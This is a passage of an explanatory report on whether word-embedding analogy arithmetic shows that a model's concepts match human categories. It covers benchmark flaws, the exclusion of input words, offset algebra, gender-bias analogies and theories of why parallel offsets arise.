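# Do Embedding Analogies Show That a Model's Concepts Match Human Categories?

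## What is an embedding analogy, and what would a match with human categories be?

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a computer model uses to represent a word or some other item. Models learn these vectors from large amounts of text, and words that appear in similar contexts usually end up with similar vectors. In some well-known sets of embeddings, subtracting the vector for *man* from the vector for *king* and adding the vector for *woman* gives a vector whose nearest word, excluding those three, is *queen*. Calculations like this are called embedding analogies. Many readers take them as a sign that the model has divided the world into the categories people use.

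Whether those readers are right matters to anyone studying how an AI system works internally. A researcher who finds a regular direction in a model's vectors usually gives it a human name, such as "gender" or "capital city", and then expects the model to handle new cases as a person would. That expectation is mistaken if the name fits only the cases the researcher checked. The analogies also look like early support for the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many kinds of mind, including AI systems, converge on the same concepts because of how the world is structured.

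### The arithmetic

The famous analogies come from static embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. *Bank*, for example, has one vector for both its river and money senses. The best-known sources of these embeddings are word2vec, which Google released in 2013, and GloVe, which came later. A vector typically holds about 300 unlabeled numbers.

Two numbers are enough to show the method. Suppose *man* is (1, 1), *woman* is (1, 3), *king* is (4, 1) and *queen* is (4, 3). The difference between the vectors of two words is their offset. The offset from *man* to *woman* is (1 − 1, 3 − 1), or (0, 2), and the offset from *king* to *queen* is also (0, 2). So the step that leads from *man* to *woman* leads from *king* to *queen* as well:

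king − man + woman = (4 − 1 + 1, 1 − 1 + 3) = (4, 3) = queen

The four points are the corners of a parallelogram (here a rectangle), which gives the parallelogram rule its name. Under this rule, the answer to A:B::C:?, read as "A is to B as C is to what?", is the word nearest to B − A + C.

In a real embedding the sum almost never lands exactly on a word, so "nearest" needs a measure. The usual one is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

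cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top line multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results; the bottom line multiplies their lengths. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. It measures only direction, so it can be higher for a word that is farther away. In the toy example, *queen* has a cosine of 19/(5√17), about 0.92, with *king* and 7/(5√2), about 0.99, with *man*. *King* is closer to *queen* when the points are plotted, but *man* and *queen* lie in almost the same direction from the origin.

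Researchers normally exclude the three input words from the possible answers. They also check only the top answer, which can make the method look better than it is. Church (2016), in *Word2Vec*, listed the ten words closest to king − man + woman in the vectors that Google trained on news text. *Queen* came first, but only two of the ten were feminine and singular, as the answer should be.

### From animal ratings to word2vec

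The parallelogram model of analogy is forty years older than word2vec and began as a theory of human reasoning. In *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) used a map of thirty common mammals made by the psychologist Nancy Henley. She had asked people to rate how different each pair of animals was, from 0 to 10, and used the ratings to place the animals in a space with three dimensions, roughly size, ferocity and humanness. Under Rumelhart and Abrahamson's theory, a person completing the analogy A:B::C:? favours the animal closest to the point B − A + C.

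Rumelhart and Abrahamson drew the animals for their problems at random, so many of the problems have no relation that anyone could easily name. In one problem, fox is to horse as chipmunk is to antelope, donkey, elephant or wolf, and the listed solution is elephant. Thirty-five students each ranked the four possible answers to thirty such problems. They ranked the animal nearest the predicted point first 70.9% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. In a later experiment, students learned three invented animals purely from analogies. Their ratings of how much these animals differed from real mammals had correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 with distances on Henley's map.

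The two psychologists did not think the rule was general. They saw a problem with hierarchies and asked where the word *animal* would go in a space of animals. If "is a kind of" were a single offset, then animal − fox would equal animal − horse, so *fox* would equal *horse* and every animal would have the same vector. If the offsets only had to point in the same direction, all the animals would lie along one line running out from *animal*, which is hardly better. Real embeddings only have to satisfy the rule roughly, so this doesn't prove that they fail. But the parallelogram is poorly suited to the relation between a thing and its category, which is the relation a reader interested in categories would most like to test.

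*Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) reports that little progress followed for decades, until word embeddings revived the model. The king and queen sum was already known when *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) described the two training methods behind word2vec. One method predicts a word from the four words before it and the four after. The other, skip-gram, predicts a word's neighbours from the word itself. Neither method trains on analogies, but skip-gram vectors scored 55% on the paper's analogy questions about meaning and 59% on those about grammar. Vectors from an older kind of neural network, trained on the same text, scored 9% and 36%. Random guessing from the vocabulary of 82,000 words would have scored close to zero.

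The original 1973 experiment used vectors derived from human judgments to predict students' analogies. In the 2013 revival, the vectors came from text and were tested against an answer key compiled by researchers, rather than against students' responses.

### The two standard test sets

That answer key became the usual benchmark. It has 19,544 questions of fourteen types. Five types, with 8,869 questions, concern meaning. They cover common capitals (Athens:Greece), all capitals (Astana:Kazakhstan), currencies (Iran:rial), American cities and their states (Chicago:Illinois), and male and female terms (brother:sister). The other nine, with 10,675 questions, concern word forms, such as great:greater, mouse:mice and walking:walked. None of the fourteen types pairs a thing with its category.

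Mikolov and colleagues wrote lists of word pairs by hand and joined two pairs to make each question. Their 68 American cities alone produced about 2,500 questions. They left out names of more than one word, such as New York, and accepted only exact matches, so synonyms counted as mistakes.

Joining pairs of words produces many questions from a small list. *SubGram* (2018), a paper on building word vectors from parts of words, reports that the 10,675 grammar questions use just 313 distinct pairs. Church found that every answer in the whole set is one of 905 words, and that the third word of a question determines the fourth 85% of the time. He used these regularities to build a deliberate cheat, which got 98.7% right.

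Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, objected that capitals and their countries make up 56.72% of the meaning questions in the older benchmark, so one relation can dominate the average score. Their broader Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS) has forty relations in four groups of ten, with fifty word pairs per relation. They report a total of 99,200 questions, although joining each pair to every other pair in its relation would give 98,000. BATS accepts more than one answer where several are correct, such as both *mammal* and *canine* for *dog*.

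The same GloVe vectors that scored 80.4% on the older set scored 28.5% on BATS. The table breaks down the results for a GloVe model with slightly different settings. It comes from *Bigger analogy test set (State of the art)*, a results page of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

| BATS group | Examples | GloVe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection | student:students, strong:stronger, follow:followed | 59.9% |
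| Derivation | life:lifeless, able:unable, argue:argument | 10.2% |
| Dictionary relations | plum:fruit, car:engine, sofa:couch, up:down | 10.9% |
| Encyclopedic relations | Athens:Greece, fox:den, blood:red, actor:actress | 31.5% |

BATS does include pairs of a thing and its category, and they score about as badly as one would expect from the algebra. Gladkova and colleagues also tested vectors built from word counts. In one series, they kept the vectors at 1,000 numbers and varied how far from a word they counted its neighbours, from two words to eight. Accuracy never rose above 11% for animals (cat:feline) or 5% for mixed items (plum:fruit, shirt:clothes), while capitals reached 79%. They noted that a low score could mean either that the vectors lack the relation or that the offset method fails to retrieve it. According to the ACL page, methods that use a whole set of example pairs instead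 of one do considerably better on the same vectors, which suggests the second explanation.

### Concepts, categories and four kinds of match

According to the psychologists Medin and Rips, there is broad agreement in cognitive science that a concept is something in the mind that singles out a group of things, and that the group itself is the category. A person's concept of a bird, for example, picks out the category of all birds. Cognitive scientists agree on much less beyond that. For this report, it is enough to know that "the model's concepts match ours" can mean four different things.

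A match can mean that the model's categories have the same members as human ones. Whatever identifies birds in the model's vectors would then include robins and penguins but exclude bats.

It can mean that the same relations hold between members, so that Paris stands to France in the model as Beijing stands to China.

A match could also extend to the graded structure of a category. People judge a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, and they hesitate over borderline cases, such as whether an olive is a fruit. Noba's *Categories and Concepts*, a teaching text, treats typicality and fuzzy boundaries as basic facts that any theory of concepts has to deal with. A model could group exactly the right animals as birds and still differ from people by treating the penguin as the most typical one.

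The match could also lie in the role a concept plays. *Concepts* (Shea, 2024) says that putting a thing under a concept lets a thinker use what they already know. For example, someone who recognizes a bird can infer that it may well fly off. The thinker can also store new facts about birds under the same concept. A model's grouping would match in this sense if it played a similar role, so that changing whether an item counts as a bird would change what the model then predicts about it.

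An analogy result is direct evidence only about relations between members, such as which city goes with which country. It gives no evidence about where a category such as capitals ends. Suppose the four points from the worked example are relabeled as France (1, 1), Paris (1, 3), China (4, 1) and Beijing (4, 3). Then Paris − France + China gives (4, 3), which is correctly Beijing. If we add Shanghai at (4, 3.2), Beijing is still the nearest word to the sum, so the score is still perfect. But Shanghai is much closer to Beijing than Paris is, so grouping cities by closeness, starting from Beijing, would include Shanghai long before Paris, even though Paris is a capital and Shanghai is not.

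Conversely, an embedding can separate two classes without encoding which of their members belong together. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, describe an embedding in which country names occupy one region and capitals another. The step from France to Beijing could then point in much the same direction as the step from France to Paris, so the shared direction would not show which capital belongs to which country. Fournier and colleagues regard correct pairing as the stronger property, and it is the one that analogy tests are meant to measure.

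The scoring ignores graded structure. A question about Astana counts as much as one about Paris, even if people find Paris a better example of a capital. The test also doesn't show that the offset between a country and its capital plays the role of a concept in the model. Word2vec learns to predict words from their neighbours, and the researcher subtracts the vectors afterwards. The model itself may never use the offset.

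## How much of an analogy score comes from the relation being tested?

The best-known analogy fails without the ban on answering with an input word. Huber points out in a post on the eScience Center blog that the word nearest to king − man + woman is *king*. *Queen* comes second, and becomes the answer only because the ban rules out *king*.

The standard analogy test bans the input words as answers, and the honest analogy test is the same test without that ban. The critics who compared the two tests used static embeddings, so their results don't automatically apply to hidden states, the vectors that a language model computes for words in context.

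### What happens when the input words are allowed

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) suggest in *Fair is Better than Sensational* that the ban on answering with a word from the question probably comes from the traditional definition of an analogy, which requires four different terms. The older benchmark follows that definition. A person asked "man is to king as woman is to what?" would also be unlikely to reply "king". Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, accepts this point but objects that a sensible rule written into the program is not a property of the vectors. If the program scores well only with the rule, the score is weaker evidence that the vectors form parallelograms.

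Linzen trained skip-gram vectors on web pages and Wikipedia and tested them on the older benchmark's questions. When he allowed the input words as answers, the word nearest to B − A + C was C in 93% of cases, B in 5%, and never A. The correct answer was therefore nearest in at most about 2% of cases.

Other embeddings do somewhat better but still lose between about a third and three-quarters of their score. Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, tested GloVe vectors of several sizes on the same benchmark. The score for vectors of 300 numbers fell from 71.85% on the standard test to 19.42% when input words were allowed as answers. Vectors of 50 numbers started lower, at 46.24%, but fell only to 30.43%. When an input word displaced the correct answer, that word was C, the answer's partner, 99% of the time. Nissim and colleagues found a similar drop, from 74% to 21%, with the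 word2vec vectors that Google trained on news text.

Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, allowed the input words as answers when they ran the test on BATS, the broader test set with forty relations. C was again the most common result. They concluded that adding the offset usually changes the vector too little to reach another word. In effect, the standard test searches near C for the closest permitted word.

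### Good scores without the offset

For some relations, the nearest permitted word is likely to be right whether or not the vectors represent the relation as a consistent offset. For the plural, *bananas* may well be the closest word to *banana* in either case. To see how often this happens, Linzen wrote simpler programs that left out parts of the calculation.

According to Rogers and colleagues, a program that ignored A and B and returned the nearest neighbour of C got 70% of the plurals right, and the full parallelogram rule added only about ten points. Another program subtracted the offset instead of adding it and still got 45% of the plurals right.

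Plurals are an extreme case. Across all fourteen question types, the full rule scored about 60%, the program that used only C scored about 24%, and a third program, which added B to C without subtracting A, scored about 31%. So roughly half of the average score depends on the complete offset.

Linzen also reversed the questions. The offset from Greece to Athens is the offset from Athens to Greece with its sign changed, so if the test measured only the consistency of offsets, a question should be equally hard in both directions. But accuracy on common capitals fell from 90% to 53% when he asked for the capital instead of the country. On American cities and states, it fell from 69% to 17%. Many cities share a state, so their offsets to it can't all be equal, which can explain part of that drop. But capitals and countries match one to one, so the same explanation doesn't apply to their 37-point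 drop. Across the fourteen types, the changes in accuracy correlated at 0.72 with the changes for the program that used only C. Much of the difference between the two directions therefore comes from which words lie near C.

Comparing embeddings by their overall scores can be misleading. Linzen's vectors trained with a window of two words on either side scored 53% overall, 42 points more than the program that used only the third word of each analogy. With a window of ten words, the score rose to 58%, but the advantage over that program fell to 33 points. The vectors trained with the smaller window therefore gave better evidence of consistent offsets, despite their lower score.

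On BATS, Rogers and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily as the correct answer got farther from C. The answer was within ten neighbours of C in nearly 40% of the questions that the rule got right, and more than ninety neighbours away in over 40% of the questions with low accuracy. They argue that no embedding could do well on every relation, because a word's synonyms, opposites, parts and typical colour can't all be its nearest neighbour. A high score on a relation is therefore partly a result of the embedding placing that relation's words close together.

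The choice of example pair also affects the answer. Rogers and colleagues tried to get from *marry* to *remarry* by adding the offset from each of ten example pairs, all verbs with and without *re-*. The distance from *marry* to *remarry* was the same each time, so any difference in the answers came from the offsets. Only *apply* and *reapply* led to *remarry*. *Acquire* and *reacquire* led to *fiancée*, *engage* and *reengage* led to *eloped*, and six of the other pairs led to *marries* or *marrying*. Some of the misses were narrow. With *engage* and *reengage*, the sum had a cosine of 0.52 with *eloped* and 0.51 with *remarry*. English speakers who noticed the *re-* would presumably get all ten right.

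### The three parts of an analogy score

Fournier and colleagues used some simple algebra to separate these effects. Call the example offset o₁ = B − A, and the offset that the test is looking for o₂ = D − C, where D is the correct answer. Apart from the lengths of the vectors, the cosine between the sum C + o₁ and D depends on their product. Multiplying out gives C · D + o₁ · D, and replacing the second D with C + o₂ gives three terms:

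(C + o₁) · D = C · D + o₁ · o₂ + o₁ · C

The term C · D is the within-pair similarity, which measures how close C and D are to each other, whatever the relation between them. The term o₁ · o₂, the offset similarity, is the only one that compares the relation in the example with the relation in the answer. The last term, o₁ · C, doesn't contain D, so it is the same for every candidate answer and doesn't affect how they rank.

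A small example shows how a test can be passed with no offset similarity at all. These five vectors all have length 1:

- China (1, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- Beijing (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0, 0)
- France (0, 0, 1, 0, 0)
- Paris (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6, 0)
- Japan (0.6, 0, 0, 0, 0.8)

The offset from France to Paris is (0, 0, −0.2, 0.6, 0), and the offset from China to Beijing is (−0.2, 0.6, 0, 0, 0). Their product is 0, so they are at right angles. Nothing about the step from France to Paris helps to find Beijing. The sum China + Paris − France is (1, 0, −0.2, 0.6, 0), which has a length of √1.4, or about 1.18. Dividing each product by that length gives the cosines:

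| Candidate | Similarity to China | Offset similarity | Third term | Cosine with the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Beijing | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Japan | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |

China is the nearest word, so a test that allows it as an answer counts this question as a failure. The standard test excludes China, so Beijing ranks first by a wide margin, but only because it is closer to China than Japan is. The offset between *banana* and *bananas* would have worked just as well if it were also at right angles to the vectors for China, Beijing and Japan.

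Real embeddings are less extreme. When Fournier and colleagues calculated the three terms for the Google News vectors on BATS, the offset similarity was positive on average for every relation, but almost always smaller than the within-pair similarity. They still consider within-pair similarity relevant, because if Paris differs from France mainly in being its capital, the two words should otherwise be alike. But words can also be alike when the relation is absent.

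The same algebra explains why the honest test usually returns C. For vectors of length 1, the sum is closer to D than to C only if

o₁ · o₂ > 1 − cos(C, D)

In the example, the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.2, so China scores higher than Beijing. The squared length of o₂ is 2(1 − cos(C, D)), so if o₁ and o₂ have the same length, the condition is met only when the cosine between them is above 0.5, an angle of less than 60°. For the inflections in BATS, such as *student* and *students*, the mean cosine between offsets in the Google News vectors is 0.295. The mean for each of the other three groups of relations is lower.

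This also helps settle a disagreement about the cause. Schluter suggested that the words in a pair are often so close that the offset between them is almost zero, and Rogers and colleagues gave a similar explanation. Fournier and colleagues disagree, because they found that the offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves. The example offset, o₁, is about the same length as o₂, which leads from C to D, so it should be long enough too. It fails because it points in the wrong direction.

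### Parallel offsets can still pair the wrong words

It might seem that the solution is to ignore the top answer and measure directly how parallel the offsets are. Fournier and colleagues call this the offset concentration of a relation. For N word pairs, with each offset ô scaled to length 1, it is the average cosine between the offsets of different pairs:

offset concentration = [1 / N(N − 1)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (ôᵢ · ôⱼ)

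A value of 1 means all the offsets point the same way, and a value of 0 means they have no direction in common. But a high value can also come from countries lying in one region and capitals in another. Suppose France is at (1, 1), China at (2, 1), Paris at (1, 11) and Beijing at (2, 11). The two true offsets are both (0, 10), so their cosine is 1. If each country is paired with the wrong capital, the offsets are (1, 10) from France to Beijing and (−1, 10) from China to Paris. Their cosine is still 99/101, or about 0.98.

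The same effect can make charts of embeddings misleading. Papers on word vectors often include a two-dimensional plot in which the lines from countries to their capitals look parallel. The usual method, principal component analysis, finds the directions in which the points are most spread out and plots the points along two of them. If countries and capitals form two clusters, the direction of greatest spread tends to run from one cluster to the other. Schluter warns that this clustering is enough to make the lines look parallel, so the plot is poor evidence of a consistent relation.

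To test the relation itself, Fournier and colleagues compared true pairs with shuffled ones. They kept the first words of a relation in place and reassigned the second words so that no true pair remained. They then calculated the cosine between every two offsets, both for the true pairs and for the shuffled ones, and asked how well the cosines separate the two sets. After repeating this for 50 shuffles, they took the average, which they call pairing consistency:

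pairing consistency = (1/50) × Σₛ AUC(T, Rₛ)

Here T is the set of cosines between true offsets, and Rₛ is the set from shuffle number s. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a cosine picked at random from T is higher than one picked at random from Rₛ. A score of 1 means every true cosine is higher than every shuffled one, and 0.5 is the score expected by chance.

The table gives their results for the Google News vectors. The re-paired column uses each relation's own words but pairs them incorrectly. The mismatched column pairs the first words of one relation with the second words of another in the same broad group, so capitals might be paired with animal sounds.

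| BATS group | Standard accuracy | Honest accuracy | Concentration, true pairs | Concentration, re-paired | Concentration, mismatched | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | .686 | .099 | .295 | .111 | .147 | .851 |
| Derivation | .158 | .005 | .156 | .088 | .120 | .679 |
| Encyclopedic relations | .198 | .203 | .198 | .170 | .260 | .559 |
| Dictionary relations | .063 | .006 | .031 | .015 | .093 | .539 |

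For inflections, the offsets of true pairs are clearly more parallel than those of shuffled pairs. Re-pairing the words reduces the concentration from .295 to .111, and a true cosine is higher than a shuffled one about 85 times in 100. For encyclopedic relations, which include capitals, re-pairing makes little difference. The concentration falls from .198 to .170, and a true cosine is higher about 56 times in 100. Mismatched categories have a concentration of .260, which is higher than that of the real relations. Even joining random first words to the real second words gives .204. The concentration falls to zero only when both words are random.

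Some of the success with capitals may therefore come from the vectors separating countries from capitals, rather than from matching each country with its own capital.

On encyclopedic relations, the honest score in the table is slightly higher than the standard one, which looks odd because the honest test allows more wrong answers. Fournier and colleagues do not explain this, but Rogers and colleagues had earlier described a feature of BATS that favours the honest test. For some questions, the correct answer is one of the input words, which the standard test excludes. For example, the answer to "snow is to white as sugar is to what?" is *white*. They found this problem in four relations, all encyclopedic, which pair countries with languages, things with colours, animals with their young, and animals with their shelters.

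### A flawed test is not proof that the regularities are absent

The critics had shown that a high score is weak evidence of consistent offsets. Some also seemed to suggest that the original discovery was a mistake. Fournier and colleagues object that that suggestion confuses the test with what it was meant to measure.

In 2014, Levy and Goldberg tried choosing the word whose offset from C was most nearly parallel to the example offset, ignoring how close the word was to C. This method failed on questions that the usual rule got right, which seemed to be direct evidence against the regularities. Fournier and colleagues answer that a relation can be present even if the correct word's offset isn't the most parallel in the whole vocabulary, and that the proper comparison is with shuffled pairs of the same words. By that standard, all four groups in the table are above chance, while the artificial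 sets Fournier and colleagues built without any true pairing scored almost exactly 0.5.

The reply is convincing for inflections, fairly good for derivations, and much less convincing for relations of meaning. Dictionary relations, the group that contains pairs of a thing and its category, have the lowest pairing consistency in the table, at .539. That is an average over ten relations, so one of them could still be strong, but it gives little support to the idea that "is a kind of" is a direction in the vectors. The king and queen example is also unusually favourable. Huber notes that in work by Finley and colleagues, vector arithmetic did particularly badly on relations of word meaning, with male and female pairs a notable exception.

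Rogers and colleagues tested LRCos, one of the more accurate methods that learn from many example pairs. To find the female counterpart of *king*, LRCos trains a classifier to recognize words such as *sister*, *wife* and *woman*, then looks for the word closest to *king* that the classifier accepts. It did just as well when it could return the input words as answers. But it did better when the answer was close to C (*king* in this example), and it needs the answers to form a recognizable class. Synonyms don't form one, because the synonym of *car* and the synonym of *snake* have nothing in common that a classifier could learn.

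The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between models. Fournier and colleagues tested six sets of static embeddings, including Numberbatch, which combines text statistics with an existing database of general knowledge. On inflections, Numberbatch scored .360 on the standard test, far below word2vec's .686, but its pairing consistency was .924, the highest of the six. On encyclopedic relations, it scored .056 on the standard test, compared with word2vec's .198, but again had the highest pairing consistency, at .674. The standard test therefore ranks word2vec above Numberbatch on both groups, even though Numberbatch's relations are more regular.

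### The doctor and the nurse

The ban on input words also affected a debate about prejudice in embeddings. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) reported the analogy in its title from the Google News vectors, along with "father is to doctor as mother is to nurse". Analogies like these became widely quoted evidence that embeddings pick up stereotypes from text.

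Nissim and colleagues pointed out that the usual code can't complete "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" with *doctor*, which is arguably the unbiased answer. They changed the code to allow it and ran three of the well-known questions again on the same vectors:

| Question | Standard test | Honest test |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to ? | nurse | doctor |
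| man is to computer programmer as woman is to ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

The comparison shows that the answer *nurse* can't be taken as a preference for *nurse* over *doctor*, because *doctor* was not an option. The right-hand column doesn't show that the vectors are unbiased, though. When input words are allowed as answers, the test returns one of them most of the time, whatever the relation, so *doctor* was always the likely result.

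Bolukbasi and colleagues also had a more systematic method, which did not start from a chosen profession. They took *she* and *he* as a seed and looked through the vocabulary for other pairs of words, x and y, that differed in a similar direction. Each pair got the score

S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if |x − y| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

The distance limit was meant to keep the two words related in meaning. Ten American crowd workers then judged each of the 150 resulting analogies. At least half the workers rated 72 of the analogies as appropriate to gender, such as *queen* and *king*, and 29 as stereotyped, such as *nurse* and *surgeon*.

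This method avoids hand-picked questions, but it still can't return a profession as its own counterpart, because the offset between *doctor* and *doctor* is zero and the formula gives that pair no score. The results also depend on the settings. Bolukbasi and colleagues used only the 50,000 most frequent words, which left out *gynecologist*, at number 51,839. When Nissim and colleagues applied the formula to "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", they got *midwife* with those settings, *nurse* with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and *gynecologist* with one of 100,000. They got *doctors* when they kept the 50,000 words but tightened the distance limit from 1 to 0.8.

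People's expectations can also affect which analogies they report. Nissim and colleagues describe how Manzini and colleagues reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". The code had reversed the question, so the vectors had actually produced "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". Manzini and colleagues had looked down the list of top answers to the reversed question and found what looked like evidence of prejudice against black people. They corrected the mistake in later versions of the paper.

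*Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson, 2020) argues that the homemaker analogy is due to word similarity rather than to prejudice in society. Because *man* and *woman* have very similar vectors, the analogy method tends to find words that are similar to each other. The paper also found that measures of a single word's gender bias are unstable. With *she* and *he* as the reference pair, one common measure scored *surgeon* as male and *surgeons* as female. Another scored *surgeon* as male with *she* and *he*, but as female with *woman* and *man*.

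None of these critics claims that embeddings are free of bias, and Bolukbasi and colleagues also had evidence that did not depend on analogies. They placed occupations along the line from *she* to *he* and found a correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was. The order of the occupations was also similar in the word2vec and GloVe vectors (a correlation of 0.81). The instability that Zhang and colleagues found is a reason for caution about any single word in such a list, but it doesn't account for agreement across hundreds of occupations.

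It remains unclear which relation an answer expresses. The top ten answers to "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" include *gynecologist*, *obstetrician* and *midwife*. A reader who expects a stereotype about women's jobs may see one here, but these are also professions that treat women. When Nissim and colleagues replaced *woman* with *dog* and allowed the input words as answers, the answer was *veterinarian*.

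## Why do embeddings form parallelograms at all?

Word2vec and GloVe are not trained on analogies, yet the offsets between their word vectors are more parallel than chance would predict, most clearly for word forms such as *student* and *students*. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) suggested that skip-gram produces regular offsets because the model is nearly linear. The paper also gave a reason to doubt this, since recurrent neural networks, which are far from linear, got much better at analogies as their training text grew. Most later explanations attribute the regular offsets to the training text.

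### From word counts to vectors

Word2vec and GloVe both learn from co-occurrence, or how often two words appear near each other. Raw counts are a poor guide to which words belong together, because a common word like *the* appears near almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the real frequency of a pair with the frequency expected by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

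Here p(x, y) is the probability that a pair of nearby words is x and y, and p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of each word on its own. Suppose one word in 500 is *king* and one in 1,000 is *crown*. If the text were randomly shuffled, about 2 in every million pairs of nearby words would be *king* and *crown*. If the actual text has 40 per million, the ratio is 20 and the PMI is log 20, or about 3.0. A PMI of zero means two words co-occur exactly as often as they would by chance, and a negative PMI means they co-occur less often.

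Word2vec learns two vectors for each word, one for when it is the target and one for when it is part of another word's context. Most users throw the context vectors away. Ethayarajh and two colleagues build on a proof by Levy and Goldberg in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018). The proof shows that if skip-gram training succeeded perfectly, the vectors would satisfy

x · y_c = PMI(x, y) − log k

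where x is a word vector, y_c is a context vector, and k is the number of random word pairs that the training contrasts with each real pair. GloVe aims for the logarithm of the raw count minus a learned correction for each word. If the corrections match how common the words are, this is PMI again, apart from a constant.

Real embeddings can only approximate this. A vocabulary of 100,000 words has 10 billion PMI values, but two 300-number vectors per word contain only 60 million numbers, so training keeps the broad patterns and loses detail. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (Fournier and Dunbar, 2021) used 100 million characters of Wikipedia to measure how closely trained word2vec vectors match vectors calculated directly from the PMI values. The average correlation was 0.64 over the 10,000 most common words.

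The formula also connects offsets to text. Subtracting the equation for *queen* from the equation for *king* cancels log k, which leaves, for any context word c,

(king − queen) · c = PMI(king, c) − PMI(queen, c) = log [ p(c | king) / p(c | queen) ]

where p(c | king) is the probability of finding c near *king*. So king − queen equals man − woman if, for every context word,

p(c | king) / p(c | queen) = p(c | man) / p(c | woman)

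For example, if *his* is three times as common near *king* as near *queen*, it also has to be three times as common near *man* as near *woman*. The two ratios also have to match for *throne*, *beard* and every other word. Pennington and colleagues, who created GloVe, proposed this rule without proving it. Ethayarajh and colleagues later proved it for a perfect skip-gram embedding, as long as the context vectors are varied enough that any difference between two offsets would change at least one of the ratios. But the rule doesn't explain why the ratios in the text should match.

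### Two earlier explanations

The main theorem in the same paper concerns how often the words in the analogy co-occur with each other. It uses an adjusted form of PMI, called co-occurrence shifted PMI:

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y)

Under the theorem's assumptions, the higher the csPMI of two words, the closer their vectors. Opposite sides of a parallelogram have equal lengths, so for the four words to form one, *king* and *queen* must have the same csPMI as *man* and *woman*, and *king* and *man* the same as *queen* and *woman*. The four points must also lie in one plane.

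Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this on the older benchmark with vectors trained on Wikipedia. If the theorem describes real embeddings, analogies should be easier to solve when the word pairs in a relation have similar csPMI values. Across the fourteen question types, accuracy and the variance in csPMI correlated at −0.70. The table shows five of the types.

| Relation | Median co-occurrences per pair | Variance in csPMI | Accuracy |
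|---|---|---|---|
| Common capitals | 3,436.5 | 0.345 | 95.4% |
| Cities and states | 4,483 | 2.979 | 74.4% |
| Comparatives | 194.5 | 1.160 | 87.2% |
| Opposites | 49 | 3.003 | 55.4% |
| Currencies | 19 | 4.008 | 9.2% |

Currencies have the least data, the highest variance and the lowest accuracy. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the shortage of data. But frequency can't be the only factor, because comparatives are much rarer than pairs of cities and states, yet they have higher accuracy and lower variance.

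The evidence for the theorem itself is weaker. It predicts an exact straight-line relation between csPMI and the squared distance between two vectors, but the measured correlation was only about 0.5. The theorem also assumes that the context vectors are a scaled copy of the word vectors. Allen and Hospedales (2019) point out in *Analogies Explained* that word and context vectors can't be identical for real text, because the table of their products would then have to meet a mathematical condition that real PMI tables break. The same argument applies to scaled copies. Fournier and Dunbar add that four words are unlikely to lie in one plane when real offsets are so far from parallel. Ethayarajh and colleagues accept that the conditions are idealized but maintain that they can still help explain why the arithmetic works.

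Allen and Hospedales' own explanation relies on paraphrase. They say *king* paraphrases the set {man, royal} if the words that appear near *king* are the same ones that appear where *man* and *royal* occur together. The king and queen analogy requires {king, woman} to paraphrase {queen, man}, so passages with both *king* and *woman* should have the same surrounding words as passages with both *queen* and *man*. They derived an equation in which the parallelogram is exact apart from error terms. One measures how imperfect the paraphrase is, and the others measure how much the words within each set depend on each other.

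Fournier and Dunbar calculated these errors for the relations in BATS. Only 16% of the sets had both words within the same five-word window anywhere in the text, so the paraphrase error was undefined for the rest. Allen and Hospedales had anticipated this problem and assumed a text and window large enough for every combination to appear. But word2vec vectors trained on the same small text, with the same window, still scored about as well on BATS as expected, so that performance evidently did not depend on those combinations appearing.

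For the sets that did occur, Fournier and Dunbar ranked all 100 million possible pairs of common words by how well they paraphrased the first set. The pair that completed the analogy usually ranked in the millions. Paraphrase errors were also similar across relations, even though accuracy varies greatly. This is strong evidence that paraphrase doesn't explain why the analogies work.

### Words as lists of attributes

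A newer explanation borrows an old idea from psychology, that people's knowledge of a word can be written as a list of features. In the model that Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) present in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, every word has d attributes, each with a value of +1 or −1. The central assumption is that each attribute affects a word's neighbours independently. If two words share a value, they co-occur more often by a factor that is the same whatever their other attributes are. The ratio inside the PMI formula, M, is then a product with one factor for each attribute:

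M(x, y) = p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) = f₁(x₁, y₁) × f₂(x₂, y₂) × … × f_d(x_d, y_d)

The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

PMI(x, y) = log M(x, y) = log f₁(x₁, y₁) + log f₂(x₂, y₂) + … + log f_d(x_d, y_d)

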